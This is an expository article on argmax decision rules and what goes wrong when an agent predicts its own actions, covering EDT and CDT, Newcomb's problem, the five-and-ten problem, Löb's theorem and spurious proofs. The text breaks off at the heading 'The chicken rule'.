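# Argmax decision rules and how they fail when an agent predicts its own actions

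## What an argmax decision rule is and how an agent comes to predict itself

An argmax decision rule is a procedure for choosing among actions: predict what each action would bring, put a value on each prediction, and take the action whose value is highest. The name abbreviates "argument of the maximum". The maximum of a quantity is its highest value, and the argmax is the option at which the quantity reaches that value. If a shopkeeper expects a profit of $200 from opening on Sunday and $50 from staying shut, the maximum is $200 and the argmax is "open". (The argmin is the option at which a quantity is lowest, which is the one to look for when the quantity is a cost.) Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that belong to the world they act on, note that decision theory and artificial intelligence typically try to compute something of the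 form

$$\underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\; f(a),$$

where $A$ is the set of available actions and $f$ gives each action a score.

The usual score is expected utility. A utility function $u$ assigns every outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's lights, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the rule, which they credit to the statistician Leonard Savage, as

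$$\underset{a \in A}{\arg\max} \sum_{e} P_a(e)\,u(e).$$

Here $e$ runs over the possible outcomes and $P_a(e)$ is the probability of outcome $e$ if the agent takes action $a$. Carrying out the formula takes four steps:

1. List the available actions.
2. Predict the outcome of each, usually as a set of probabilities.
3. Compare the actions by the expected utility of what the agent predicts for them.
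4. Act: carry out the one that came out highest.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, remark that this looks trivial until someone has to say which actions are available and what "would happen" if the agent took each. They set the first question aside and focus on the second. A forum post, *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, likewise separates constructing counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what would happen, from evaluating them. For example, a cautious agent could keep its predictions and compare actions by their worst outcome instead of their average.

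### Agents outside and inside the world they model

The shopkeeper can predict Sunday's takings without predicting her own decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe a pure case of this, in which an agent called Alexei plays a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but for any candidate game he can work out what each sequence of presses would produce without considering his own brain.

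Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, and they think this is why the assumption is so common in AI research.

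An embedded agent is part of the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant call their example agent Emmy. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, so a good enough model of the world includes a description of her, which carries information about what she will do. Her choice is thus one of the facts about her environment. She will make only one choice, so it is unclear what her model should contain for the options she doesn't choose.

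Self-prediction (a belief, proof or learned estimate that an agent holds about its own upcoming action) can arise in several ways. The most direct is for the agent to know its own code. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that knows its deterministic program and its inputs already knows its output. Real reasoners are not ideal in this sense, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that the problem remains without this assumption.

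Agents also come to predict themselves because they have to predict each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical paper mostly from Google, starts from the observation that others in the environment form beliefs about an agent. To predict them, the agent has to work out what they expect of it, which requires a model of itself as seen from outside.

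Ordinary planning also leads an agent to predict itself, because the value of a move today depends on what the agent does tomorrow. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns a model of its own policy, uses it to estimate what will happen after its next action, and maximises only over that action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in much the same way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

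Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it can model itself without treating itself as part of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues instead give their agent a single probability distribution $\rho$ over everything it will do and see. If $h$ is the history so far, $a$ the agent's next action and $e$ what it sees next, then $\rho(a \mid h)$ is its self-model and $\rho(e \mid h, a)$ is its model of the environment. Because one distribution covers both, the agent's own action becomes evidence about the rest of the world. For instance, if another agent runs the same code, the first agent's cooperation is a reason to expect the other to cooperate too.

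### Three ways to make the prediction

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree mainly about whether an agent should use that evidence. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected one-boxing, so the contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses.

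Everitt and colleagues add a hidden state $s$ to the model, here "full" or "empty". Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the action whose performance would be the best news. It takes expected utility conditional on the action:

$$\underset{a}{\arg\max} \sum_e P(e \mid a)\,u(e), \qquad P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a).$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells it to choose the action with the best expected effects. It treats the choice as an intervention from outside, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which cuts every link between the action and its causes:

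$$\underset{a}{\arg\max} \sum_e P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(e), \qquad P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

EDT and CDT use the same argmax and the same utilities. They differ only in the last factor, which is $P(s \mid a)$ for EDT and $P(s)$ for CDT. Suppose the predictor errs one time in a hundred and the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under CDT, the values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, and two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead whatever probability the agent starts with. EDT favors one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

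Philosophers have not settled whether one-boxing or two-boxing is correct. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing. Their paper also gives a case where EDT does badly. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Half of all agents carry the parasite, and 80% of infected agents pet the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy ones. Petting adds 1 to the agent's utility and having the parasite subtracts 10. Under EDT, the expected utility is −7 for petting and −2 for abstaining, so the agent abstains, although petting does not cause infection. Under CDT, the values are −4 and −5, so the agent pets the kitten.

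A proof-based agent makes the prediction without probabilities. Treat the agent as a program $A()$ that returns an action, and the world as a program $U()$ that contains the agent and returns a utility. The agent searches for proofs, in some formal theory $T$ such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, of sentences of the form "if I do this, the utility is that", and takes the action with the highest proven utility:

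$$\underset{a}{\arg\max}\; \max\{\,u : T \text{ proves } A()=a \rightarrow U()=u\,\}.$$

Soares and Fallenstein's version of the algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first option that provably leads to the outcome being considered. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it returns a default. They offer this as a definition of a good choice rather than a program to run, because no real computer can always determine whether a proof exists. With this definition, nobody has to specify by hand where the agent is in the world. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's code, the proofs reflect this, and the agent one-boxes.

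The five-and-ten problem is even simpler. An agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. There is no predictor and no hidden information. $U()$ returns 10 if the agent takes the ten and 5 if it takes the five, so to an outside observer it is obvious that the agent should take the ten. But an agent that can work out its own action has to evaluate the other action by supposing something it knows to be false, and it is unclear what should follow from that supposition. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple proof-searching agent that takes the $5 if given enough time to search.

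### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

The list in step one can contain policies as well as single actions. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. For example, "always refuse" is a policy that gives refusing a probability of 1 in every situation.

The difference matters when someone else's behaviour depends on the policy. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can predict an AI agent perfectly from its source code. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying loses less than refusing, so a CDT agent that chooses action by action pays, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases the virus. An agent that compares whole policies finds that paying when blackmailed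 loses $100 million, while refusing when blackmailed prevents the blackmail, so it adopts the policy of refusing. It must then refuse even if the virus has been released. A perfect predictor would never release the virus against such an agent, but a predictor that makes mistakes might, and the agent would then lose at least $150 million.

EDT's decisions also depend on whether the agent conditions on its next action or its whole policy. In a longer version of the kitten problem by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can first visit a doctor, who removes any parasite but lowers the agent's utility by 4. An agent that conditions only on its next action values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it makes the visit. An agent that conditions on its whole policy treats its plan to leave kittens alone as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't go.

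### Where built systems maximise

Explicit argmax is common in working software. In Q-learning, for example, a system learns from rewards an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Its greedy choice is $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, though during training it usually takes some random actions to explore. The estimate itself involves a small self-prediction. When the system updates $Q$, it adds the highest $Q$-value in the next situation to the reward just received, which amounts to assuming that it will act greedily from then on.

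Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's MuZero maximise inside a tree search, repeatedly following the branch with the best combination of estimated value and a bonus for rarely tried moves. Meulemans and colleagues liken Self-AIXI's one-step maximisation to these programs. Best-of-n selection is a cruder method in which a language model writes n candidate answers, an evaluator (here a second model trained to score them) rates each, and the system returns the top one.

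A language model on its own does none of this. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Some settings always take the most likely one, which is an argmax over probability rather than over the value of an outcome. Training on rewards does optimise a model by pushing it towards outputs that score well. A model that writes out its options before acting may also go through something like the four steps in its text, though the sampling procedure doesn't guarantee it.

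Language-model agents do predict themselves. Their transcripts mix their own actions with the environment's responses, and a single network predicts both, which is why Meulemans and colleagues offer their idealised agent as a theoretical model of such systems. The failures involve both self-prediction and explicit maximisation, which at present mostly occur in different systems. Game-playing programs maximise explicitly in worlds that do not contain them, while language-model agents mostly do not maximise explicitly. A language-model agent that uses best-of-n selection to choose its actions does some of both.

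Safety researchers care about the rule because it would let a designer infer what an agent will do from its values and beliefs, even in situations nobody has tested. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the limits of testing with a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an evolutionary search was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. On the real hardware, the search instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that even a capable CDT agent would not fully repair its own decision procedure. It would rewrite itself to deal with predictions made after the rewrite, but would see no reason to do anything about predictions based on its earlier code.

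Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that people take the $10 easily, but nobody can yet write down the procedure they use. Until someone does, a designer can know that an agent wants money and that it knows which bill is worth more, but still can't conclude that it will take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to fail because they work out their own actions.

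## Valuing an action the agent is certain it will not take

EDT scores an action by its expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. The usual definition of a conditional probability is a ratio:

$$P(e \mid a) = \frac{P(e \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}.$$

An agent that is certain it won't take action $a$ gives $a$ a probability of 0. It must also give "$e$ and $a$" a probability of 0, since two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. The ratio of the second probability to the first is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the action has no expected utility.

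Suppose that the agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain it will take the five. The value of taking the five is 5. The value of taking the ten is

$$10 \times \frac{P(\text{gets 10 and takes the ten})}{P(\text{takes the ten})} = 10 \times \frac{0}{0}.$$

The argmax now has to compare 5 with something undefined. A program might crash, or it might skip the option with the undefined value and take the five, making its prediction about itself come true.

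An agent that is certain it won't take the ten can't value that action just by knowing that it gets $10 if it takes the ten. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the agent is just as sure of "if I take the ten, I get nothing" as it is of "if I take the ten, I get $10". A proof-based agent may even find a proof that it gets nothing if it takes the ten (a spurious proof).

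More thinking does not help, because when an agent learns some evidence $E$, its new probability for $a$ is $P(a \text{ and } E)/P(E)$, which is still 0 if $P(a)$ was 0. The agent also sees nothing that contradicts its beliefs, because it takes the five, receives what it expected, and never sees what the ten would have brought. Extra computation or a better model can leave more actions without a value. An agent that knows its own program becomes more certain of its output as it works out more of the program's consequences, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that in a deterministic world, any sufficiently accurate description gives probability 0 to every action the agent will not take.

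An agent that is certain it will take the ten is likewise missing a value for the five. It does well, but it can't have chosen the ten by comparing the value of the ten with the value of the five.

### When taking the ten would be a sign of damage

A natural repair is to make sure the agent is never completely certain what it will do. Hardware sometimes fails, so every action should have at least a tiny probability, which means all the ratios exist. Demski and Garrabrant show why this often isn't enough. Their agent almost always takes the left path, and it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would do many other harmful things, so the agent expects going right to turn out terribly, and it goes left. Demski and Garrabrant remark that something has gone wrong if this is the agent's only reason for going left.

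In the example with the two bills, suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a cosmic ray has damaged it. A damaged agent picks a bill at random and then loses it, so it ends up with nothing. A working agent takes the five, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it takes the ten.

- The probability that the agent is damaged and takes the ten is 0.0000005.
- The probability that it is working and takes the ten is about 0.000000001.
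- Given that it takes the ten, the probability that it is working is therefore about 0.002.

The expected value of taking the ten is 0.002 × $10, or two cents. The expected value of taking the five is almost exactly $5, because nearly every agent that takes the five is in working order. So the agent takes the five.

It doesn't matter much how rare the damage is. Let *h* be the probability that the agent takes the ten while working and *m* the probability that it takes the ten while damaged. The ten is worth 10*h*/(*h* + *m*) dollars, so the five is worth more roughly whenever *m* is larger than *h*. Making both probabilities a thousand times smaller doesn't change the ten's value. The belief also reinforces itself, because valuing the ten at two cents gives a working agent a reason not to take it, which lowers *h* further. If *h* falls to one in a trillion, the ten is worth about a five-hundredth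 of a cent.

An agent that expects a working version of itself to take the $10 makes the opposite mistake and treats taking the $5 as a sign of damage. This mistake is harmless because it makes the worse option look bad. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who is sure of taking the $10 and thinks "I'd have to be blind!" when asked to suppose otherwise. The thought is absurd, but the person still does fine. EDT provides no way to tell which of the two self-images is the good one.

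In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the story, the agent would pay a significant sum to be reset if it learned that it had taken the best action. They conclude that the main problem is irrelevant correlations, not undefined values. Even where the conditional probabilities exist, they include correlations with whatever could cause the agent to act that way, which have no bearing on what the action would achieve.

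An action's low probability does not distort its estimated value if the cause of the action has no other effects. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* mentions the trembling hand, an idea from game theory in which players allow for a tiny probability that they will make a move by accident. If the agent takes the $10 bill only because its hand slips, the agent still keeps the $10, so it values the action correctly. Deliberate exploration is an attempt to produce such slips.

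Giving every action a positive probability can also interfere with learning. Wyeth and Hutter analyse joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations with a single mixture of hypotheses. Every action has a positive probability, so all the conditional probabilities exist. However, a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, even if it predicts their consequences poorly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this variant can fail in a simple environment where the reward, 0 or 1, always equals the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to 0. Under ordinary AIXI's model, that probability always stays above some fixed positive number.

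These sequences are a worst case that no computer program could generate, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce one. They also show that the failure disappears in deterministic environments if the agent rescales its predictions, which need not add up to 1, so that they do. Whether rescaling works in random environments is an open question. Meulemans and colleagues instead replace the mixture. They use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. This lets the agent include itself among its hypotheses.

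### Filling the gap

The crudest fix is to assign a default value to any action whose expected utility is undefined. The table shows the results for a pessimistic default of $0 and an optimistic default of $100.

| Default | Agent is certain it will take | Value of the five | Value of the ten | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | the five | $5 | $0 | the five |
| $0 | the ten | $0 | $10 | the ten |
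| $100 | the five | $5 | $100 | the ten |
| $100 | the ten | $100 | $10 | the five |

With the pessimistic default, the agent does whatever it is certain it will do, even if that is taking the five. With the optimistic default, it always does the opposite. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a person like this, Bob, who avoids any act that a prediction gives a probability of at least 50% and does it if the probability is lower. A machine predicts Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see the prediction, but it can't show him an accurate one. The post adds that Bob could be his own prediction machine.

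An optimistic default prevents the agent from settling into a mistaken certainty. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing exploration with a rule that has a similar effect, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. But the default assigns the same high value to terrible actions. If the agent could also burn both bills, and was certain that it wouldn't, the default would value burning them at $100 too. A default equal to the true value of each action would work, but a designer who could supply those values wouldn't need the agent to calculate them.

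Hájek's more principled suggestion is to drop the ratio formula and treat conditional probabilities as basic. Some conditional probabilities seem obvious even where the ratio is undefined. For example, the probability of any statement given itself should be 1. An agent could then be certain of taking the five and still assign probability 1 to getting $10 given that it takes the ten.

But the agent could equally well give that probability to getting nothing. It could also be certain that taking the ten would damage it. The main constraint linking conditional and unconditional probabilities is that $P(e \text{ and } a) = P(e \mid a) \times P(a)$, and when $P(a)$ is 0, both sides are 0 whatever $P(e \mid a)$ is. So primitive conditional probabilities allow the right answer, but something else has to select it.

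An agent that is certain because it has read its own code faces a further problem. An ideal reasoner would see "I take the ten" as a contradiction, like 2 + 2 = 5, not just as improbable. Axioms for primitive conditional probability typically either exclude contradictions as suppositions or give every statement a probability of 1 under them, in which case getting $10 and getting nothing would both be certain. Demski and Garrabrant think that agents need to reason about logically impossible suppositions, which most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover.

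CDT evaluates an action by intervening on it instead of conditioning on it. The intervention sets the action independently of its usual causes, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the action was. In the cosmic-ray example, the probability of damage stays at one in a million, so taking the ten is worth $9.99999, and the agent takes it.

This gets both of the earlier cases right, but it requires a causal model in which the action is a single node that the agent can disconnect from its causes. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate model of a machine would contain transistors, with no basic node labelled "the action". If the agent runs on several computers, it isn't clear where to make the cut. A model that leaves out the transistors may also miss the risk that some choices take so much computation that the agent overheats.

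Intervention can also involve a world that could not exist. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs that each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Intervening on one program does not change the probability *p* that the other cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so each program defects and gets 1. The calculation includes cases where one program defects and the other cooperates, which is impossible because they are identical. Many decision theorists still think defecting is rational here, since neither program affects the other.

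### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Some philosophers would say the mistake was to let the agent have a probability for its own action. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that a decision model should not contain such probabilities, partly because they would have no use. The agent needs to know what each act would bring and how much it would like the result. It then picks the act it likes best, however probable that act was.

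His other argument is about betting. The odds people accept normally show how probable they think an event is. Someone who pays $2 for a bet that returns $5 if it rains should think rain at least 40% likely, while paying $92 for a return of $95 makes sense only if rain is about 97% likely. If the bets are instead on the bettor ordering white wine, both bring a profit of $3 to anyone who buys one and orders white. A person who would give up red wine for $3 should therefore be willing to take either bet, and a person who wouldn't should refuse both. The odds make no difference to the choice, so the bettor seems to have no probability for ordering white that the odds could show.

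*Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) applies Spohn's principle to games. A probability distribution over the whole course of a game includes each player's own moves, so on this view it can't be what any player believed at the start.

Isaac Levi summed up the position as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to its own acts and is certain that it will choose rationally. It must then give every irrational option probability 0. If only options with positive probability count as available, the irrational ones are unavailable, and the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi would rather give up the probabilities than accept principles that never exclude anything, though he grants that accepting them is not incoherent. His argument describes much the same situation as the five-and-ten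 problem, where the agent's certainty removes an option from the comparison.

Rabinowicz examined the betting argument and the argument from uselessness in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). In his reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi says Rabinowicz thinks that nobody has made a compelling case for the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, and that even if true, it would matter less for decision theory and game theory than its supporters claim.

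James Joyce, also writing in 2002, agreed that it would be a fallacy for an agent to treat "I will probably do this" as a reason to do it. He argued that neither EDT nor CDT commits this fallacy, because an act's own probability "washes out" of its expected utility. The cosmic-ray example partly supports him, since making *h* and *m* smaller by the same factor left the value of the ten unchanged. But that value still depends on the ratio of *h* to *m*, which depends on the agent's beliefs about why it would take the ten. And when the act's probability is exactly 0, the ratio formula divides by 0 and leaves the expected utility undefined.

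Hájek thinks that agents may have probabilities for their own acts, and often should. A person deliberating about wine is uncertain what they will order, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. They can surely judge that they are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. They may also have had a probability for ordering red that morning. On Levi's view, that probability must vanish when they start deliberating and reappear once they decide, though no new evidence justifies either change.

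Hájek also rejects the betting argument, because a bet can change the probability of the event it is about. For example, he is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it. Against Levi, he says that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally and still need time to work out which option is rational. Someone who is certain they won't order the white wine is still able to order it, so that option remains available in the ordinary sense.

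Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. A more modest claim seems to survive his criticisms. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines that you take the fact that you will probably stay in bed as a reason to get up. As the reason began to persuade you, you would no longer be likely to stay in bed, so you would lose the reason. White agrees with Spohn and Levi that predictions about the choice you are making now shouldn't influence it, but he leaves open whether you can have such predictions. He also notes, as Levi does, that the argument doesn't apply to later choices. If you expect to say something cruel once your mother is on the phone, that may be a good reason not to call.

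### What follows for an agent whose code can be read

For an artificial agent, a ban on self-prediction would be a design rule. A designer could stop the agent from calculating its own choice, but anyone else with the code could still run it. The ban would also have to cover other beliefs. Hájek gives the example of a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, whose wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife worrying either. Similarly, a program that knows a copy of itself is running elsewhere couldn't have a probability for what the copy will do, although that may be one of the things it most needs to predict.

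Hájek's point that deliberation takes time helps with real programs, because a program that hasn't finished computing can be uncertain about its output and compare all its options, although it may still treat some of them as evidence that it is damaged. The point doesn't help with an ideal reasoner that sees every logical consequence at once. Hájek cites Robert Stalnaker's remark that such a reasoner has no need to deliberate, and adds that Levi's slogan would then have to be that rationality crowds out deliberation. Soares and Fallenstein want a definition of the best choice that real systems could approximate, and the zero probabilities are hardest to avoid for an ideal reasoner of this kind.

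Huw Price, who had defended the ban, later suggested a compromise: an agent may have probabilities for its acts if they are "muted", meaning that they don't guide the present decision. Hájek replies that muted probabilities are still probabilities, so the proposal is a retreat from the ban. He would also like to hear more about what they are, since some accounts identify a probability by the job it does. The idea is easier to make sense of in software, where one part of a program can store a forecast of the next action to help predict other agents, while the part that compares actions ignores it. The comparison would still need predictions for the actions the agent doesn't expect to take. If it gets them by conditioning on the same beliefs about when the agent would act that way, the agent will still value the $10 at two cents.

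## Proofs about oneself that come true because they are found

A proof-based agent assigns no probabilities to its actions, so it never divides by zero. It can still go wrong by finding a spurious proof. In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof is a valid proof that the agent gets nothing if it takes the ten. The agent therefore takes the five, and because it doesn't take the ten, the sentence it proved is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that such proofs can exist even though they seem circular.

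### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. With programs and proofs coded as numbers, PA can express statements about what a program outputs and about what PA itself proves. Write $\Box P$ for "PA proves $P$". Löb's theorem is then:

$$\text{if PA proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

In words, if PA can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then PA can prove $P$ outright.

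Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates how odd Löb's theorem is with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture. If Peano arithmetic (PA) could prove the plausible claim "if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false. So PA can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" only when it can already prove $P$.

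The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$ but doesn't prove $P$. Then adding "$P$ is false" to PA as an axiom produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory proves that $P$ is false, and therefore that PA doesn't prove $P$. It also proves that if PA doesn't prove $P$, the enlarged theory is consistent. It would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

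### Why the agent takes the five

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits the standard model of a proof-based agent to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent $A()$ searches until it has proved what each action leads to in the world $U()$, then takes the action with the best outcome. Slepnev meant this as a model of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility given that its algorithm always follows that policy.

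Demski and Garrabrant use a slightly different agent, for which the failure is easier to derive. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten by default. Let $S$ be the sentence

$$(A()=5 \rightarrow U()=5) \text{ and } (A()=10 \rightarrow U()=0).$$

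Assume for now that the agent finds any proof that exists. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves $S$.
2. The agent finds the proof.
3. In $S$, the five brings 5 and the ten brings 0, so the agent takes the five.
4. $U()$ then returns 5, so the first half of $S$ is true.
5. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half is also true, because an "if" sentence with a false first part is true.
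6. So if PA proves $S$, then $S$ is true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 use nothing except the two programs, so PA can go through them too. PA therefore proves $\Box S \rightarrow S$.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $S$.
9. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Everything the agent proves here is true. If it has too little time to find the proof, it takes the ten by default, so searching for longer makes it do worse. Being unsure about its situation often doesn't prevent the problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% certain it faces a five-and-ten problem can reason the same way within that 95%.

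### How the order of the search matters

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent treats the two bills differently. In the mirror image of $S$, the five brings 0 and the ten brings 10. If PA proved that sentence, the agent wouldn't act on it. It would take the ten only if it found no proof in favour of the five, and a PA proof of the mirror image doesn't guarantee that.

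Slepnev's agent has no default, so the derivation needs something else to favour the five. Benson-Tilsen applies Löb's theorem directly to the statement that the agent takes the five:

1. PA proves from the code of $U()$ that the agent gets 5 if it takes the five, and the agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the five.
3. PA then also proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, and hence that it gets 0 if it takes the ten.
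4. The agent finds that proof before any proof of a different amount for the ten.
5. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
6. So if PA proves that the agent takes the five, the agent takes it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the five.

Step 4 is the weak point. PA also proves that taking the ten brings 10, so the argument works only if PA can prove that the agent would find the proof of 0 first. Step 1 also depends on a fact about what the agent finds. If these steps worked for every search order, the same reasoning with the bills swapped would prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that it is dangerous for a proof-searching agent to know the order in which it would find proofs.

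Benson-Tilsen also works out which orders of testing the possible amounts cause trouble. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent tests the amounts in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded amount.

For each action, the agent always records either the true amount or the first one it tests. If PA proves a false amount for an action, it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action, because the true amount is provable too. PA then proves every amount for that action, so the agent records whichever it tests first.

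For the five-and-ten problem with ties going to the ten, the theorem implies that the agent takes the five exactly when the first amount it tests for the ten is below both 5 and the first amount it tests for the five. The table shows some cases where the possible amounts are 0, 5 and 10.

| First amount tested for the five | First amount tested for the ten | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the five |
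| 10 | 0 | the five |
| 0 | 0 | the ten |
| 0 | 10 | the ten |
| 10 | 10 | the ten |

When the agent tests 0 first for both bills, it makes the right choice for a bad reason. PA proves that the agent won't take the five, so the agent records 0 for the five and takes the ten.

A programmer might set up a bad search by accident. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks proofs from a separate program and takes an action if it receives a valid proof that the action is best. Action 1 brings 5 and any other action brings 10. The program looks for a proof of the sentence "action 1 brings 5, and not taking action 1 brings at most 5", and gives the agent any proof it finds. If the sentence is provable, the agent receives the proof and takes action 1, which makes the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, so the agent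 receives a valid proof and gets 5 instead of 10.

Here the proof searcher is malicious, but Slepnev adds that one could end up with a similar searcher by accident. Suppose $U()$ runs a long calculation before it returns the 10. An honest proof that the other action is better has to include the steps of that calculation, so it is long. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it can leave out the calculation, which the agent never triggers. A searcher that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one. Demski and Garrabrant likewise note that trying short proofs first works in the plain five-and-ten problem, where the honest proofs are very short, but not in an equivalent world that is harder to predict.

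### Starting with the best outcome

The table also suggests a repair, which is to test the highest amount first for every action. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best available result if a designer knows only which actions and amounts are possible.

The algorithm described earlier, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst, avoids spurious proofs about itself. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, explains why. Suppose PA proved that the agent won't take some action. PA would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false supposition. The agent tests the best outcome first, so it would stop there. It couldn't take the action that PA had ruled out, since PA would then have proved a falsehood. It would have to take another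 action that provably leads to the best outcome, and because it actually takes that action, it would get that outcome. If PA doesn't rule out any action, then no proof relies on a false supposition, and the agent can trust what it finds.

Modal UDT is a version of this agent written in provability logic, a formal logic of what can be proved. A computer can decide every statement in this logic, so the agent no longer needs an oracle. Its designers proved that it does as well as possible on problems where the outcome provably depends only on its action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* notes that the only kind of extra axiom the agent needs for this is a strong enough assumption that its logic is consistent.

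The method is less reliable when an agent applies it to someone else's choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that can pick High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always picks Low. PA proves that the program doesn't pick Med, and therefore that picking Med would bring 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it recommends Med. The argument from consistency doesn't help, because the program picks Low whatever the algorithm concludes. An agent that evaluates its own options correctly could give bad advice, or misjudge what another agent should have done.

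### The chicken rule

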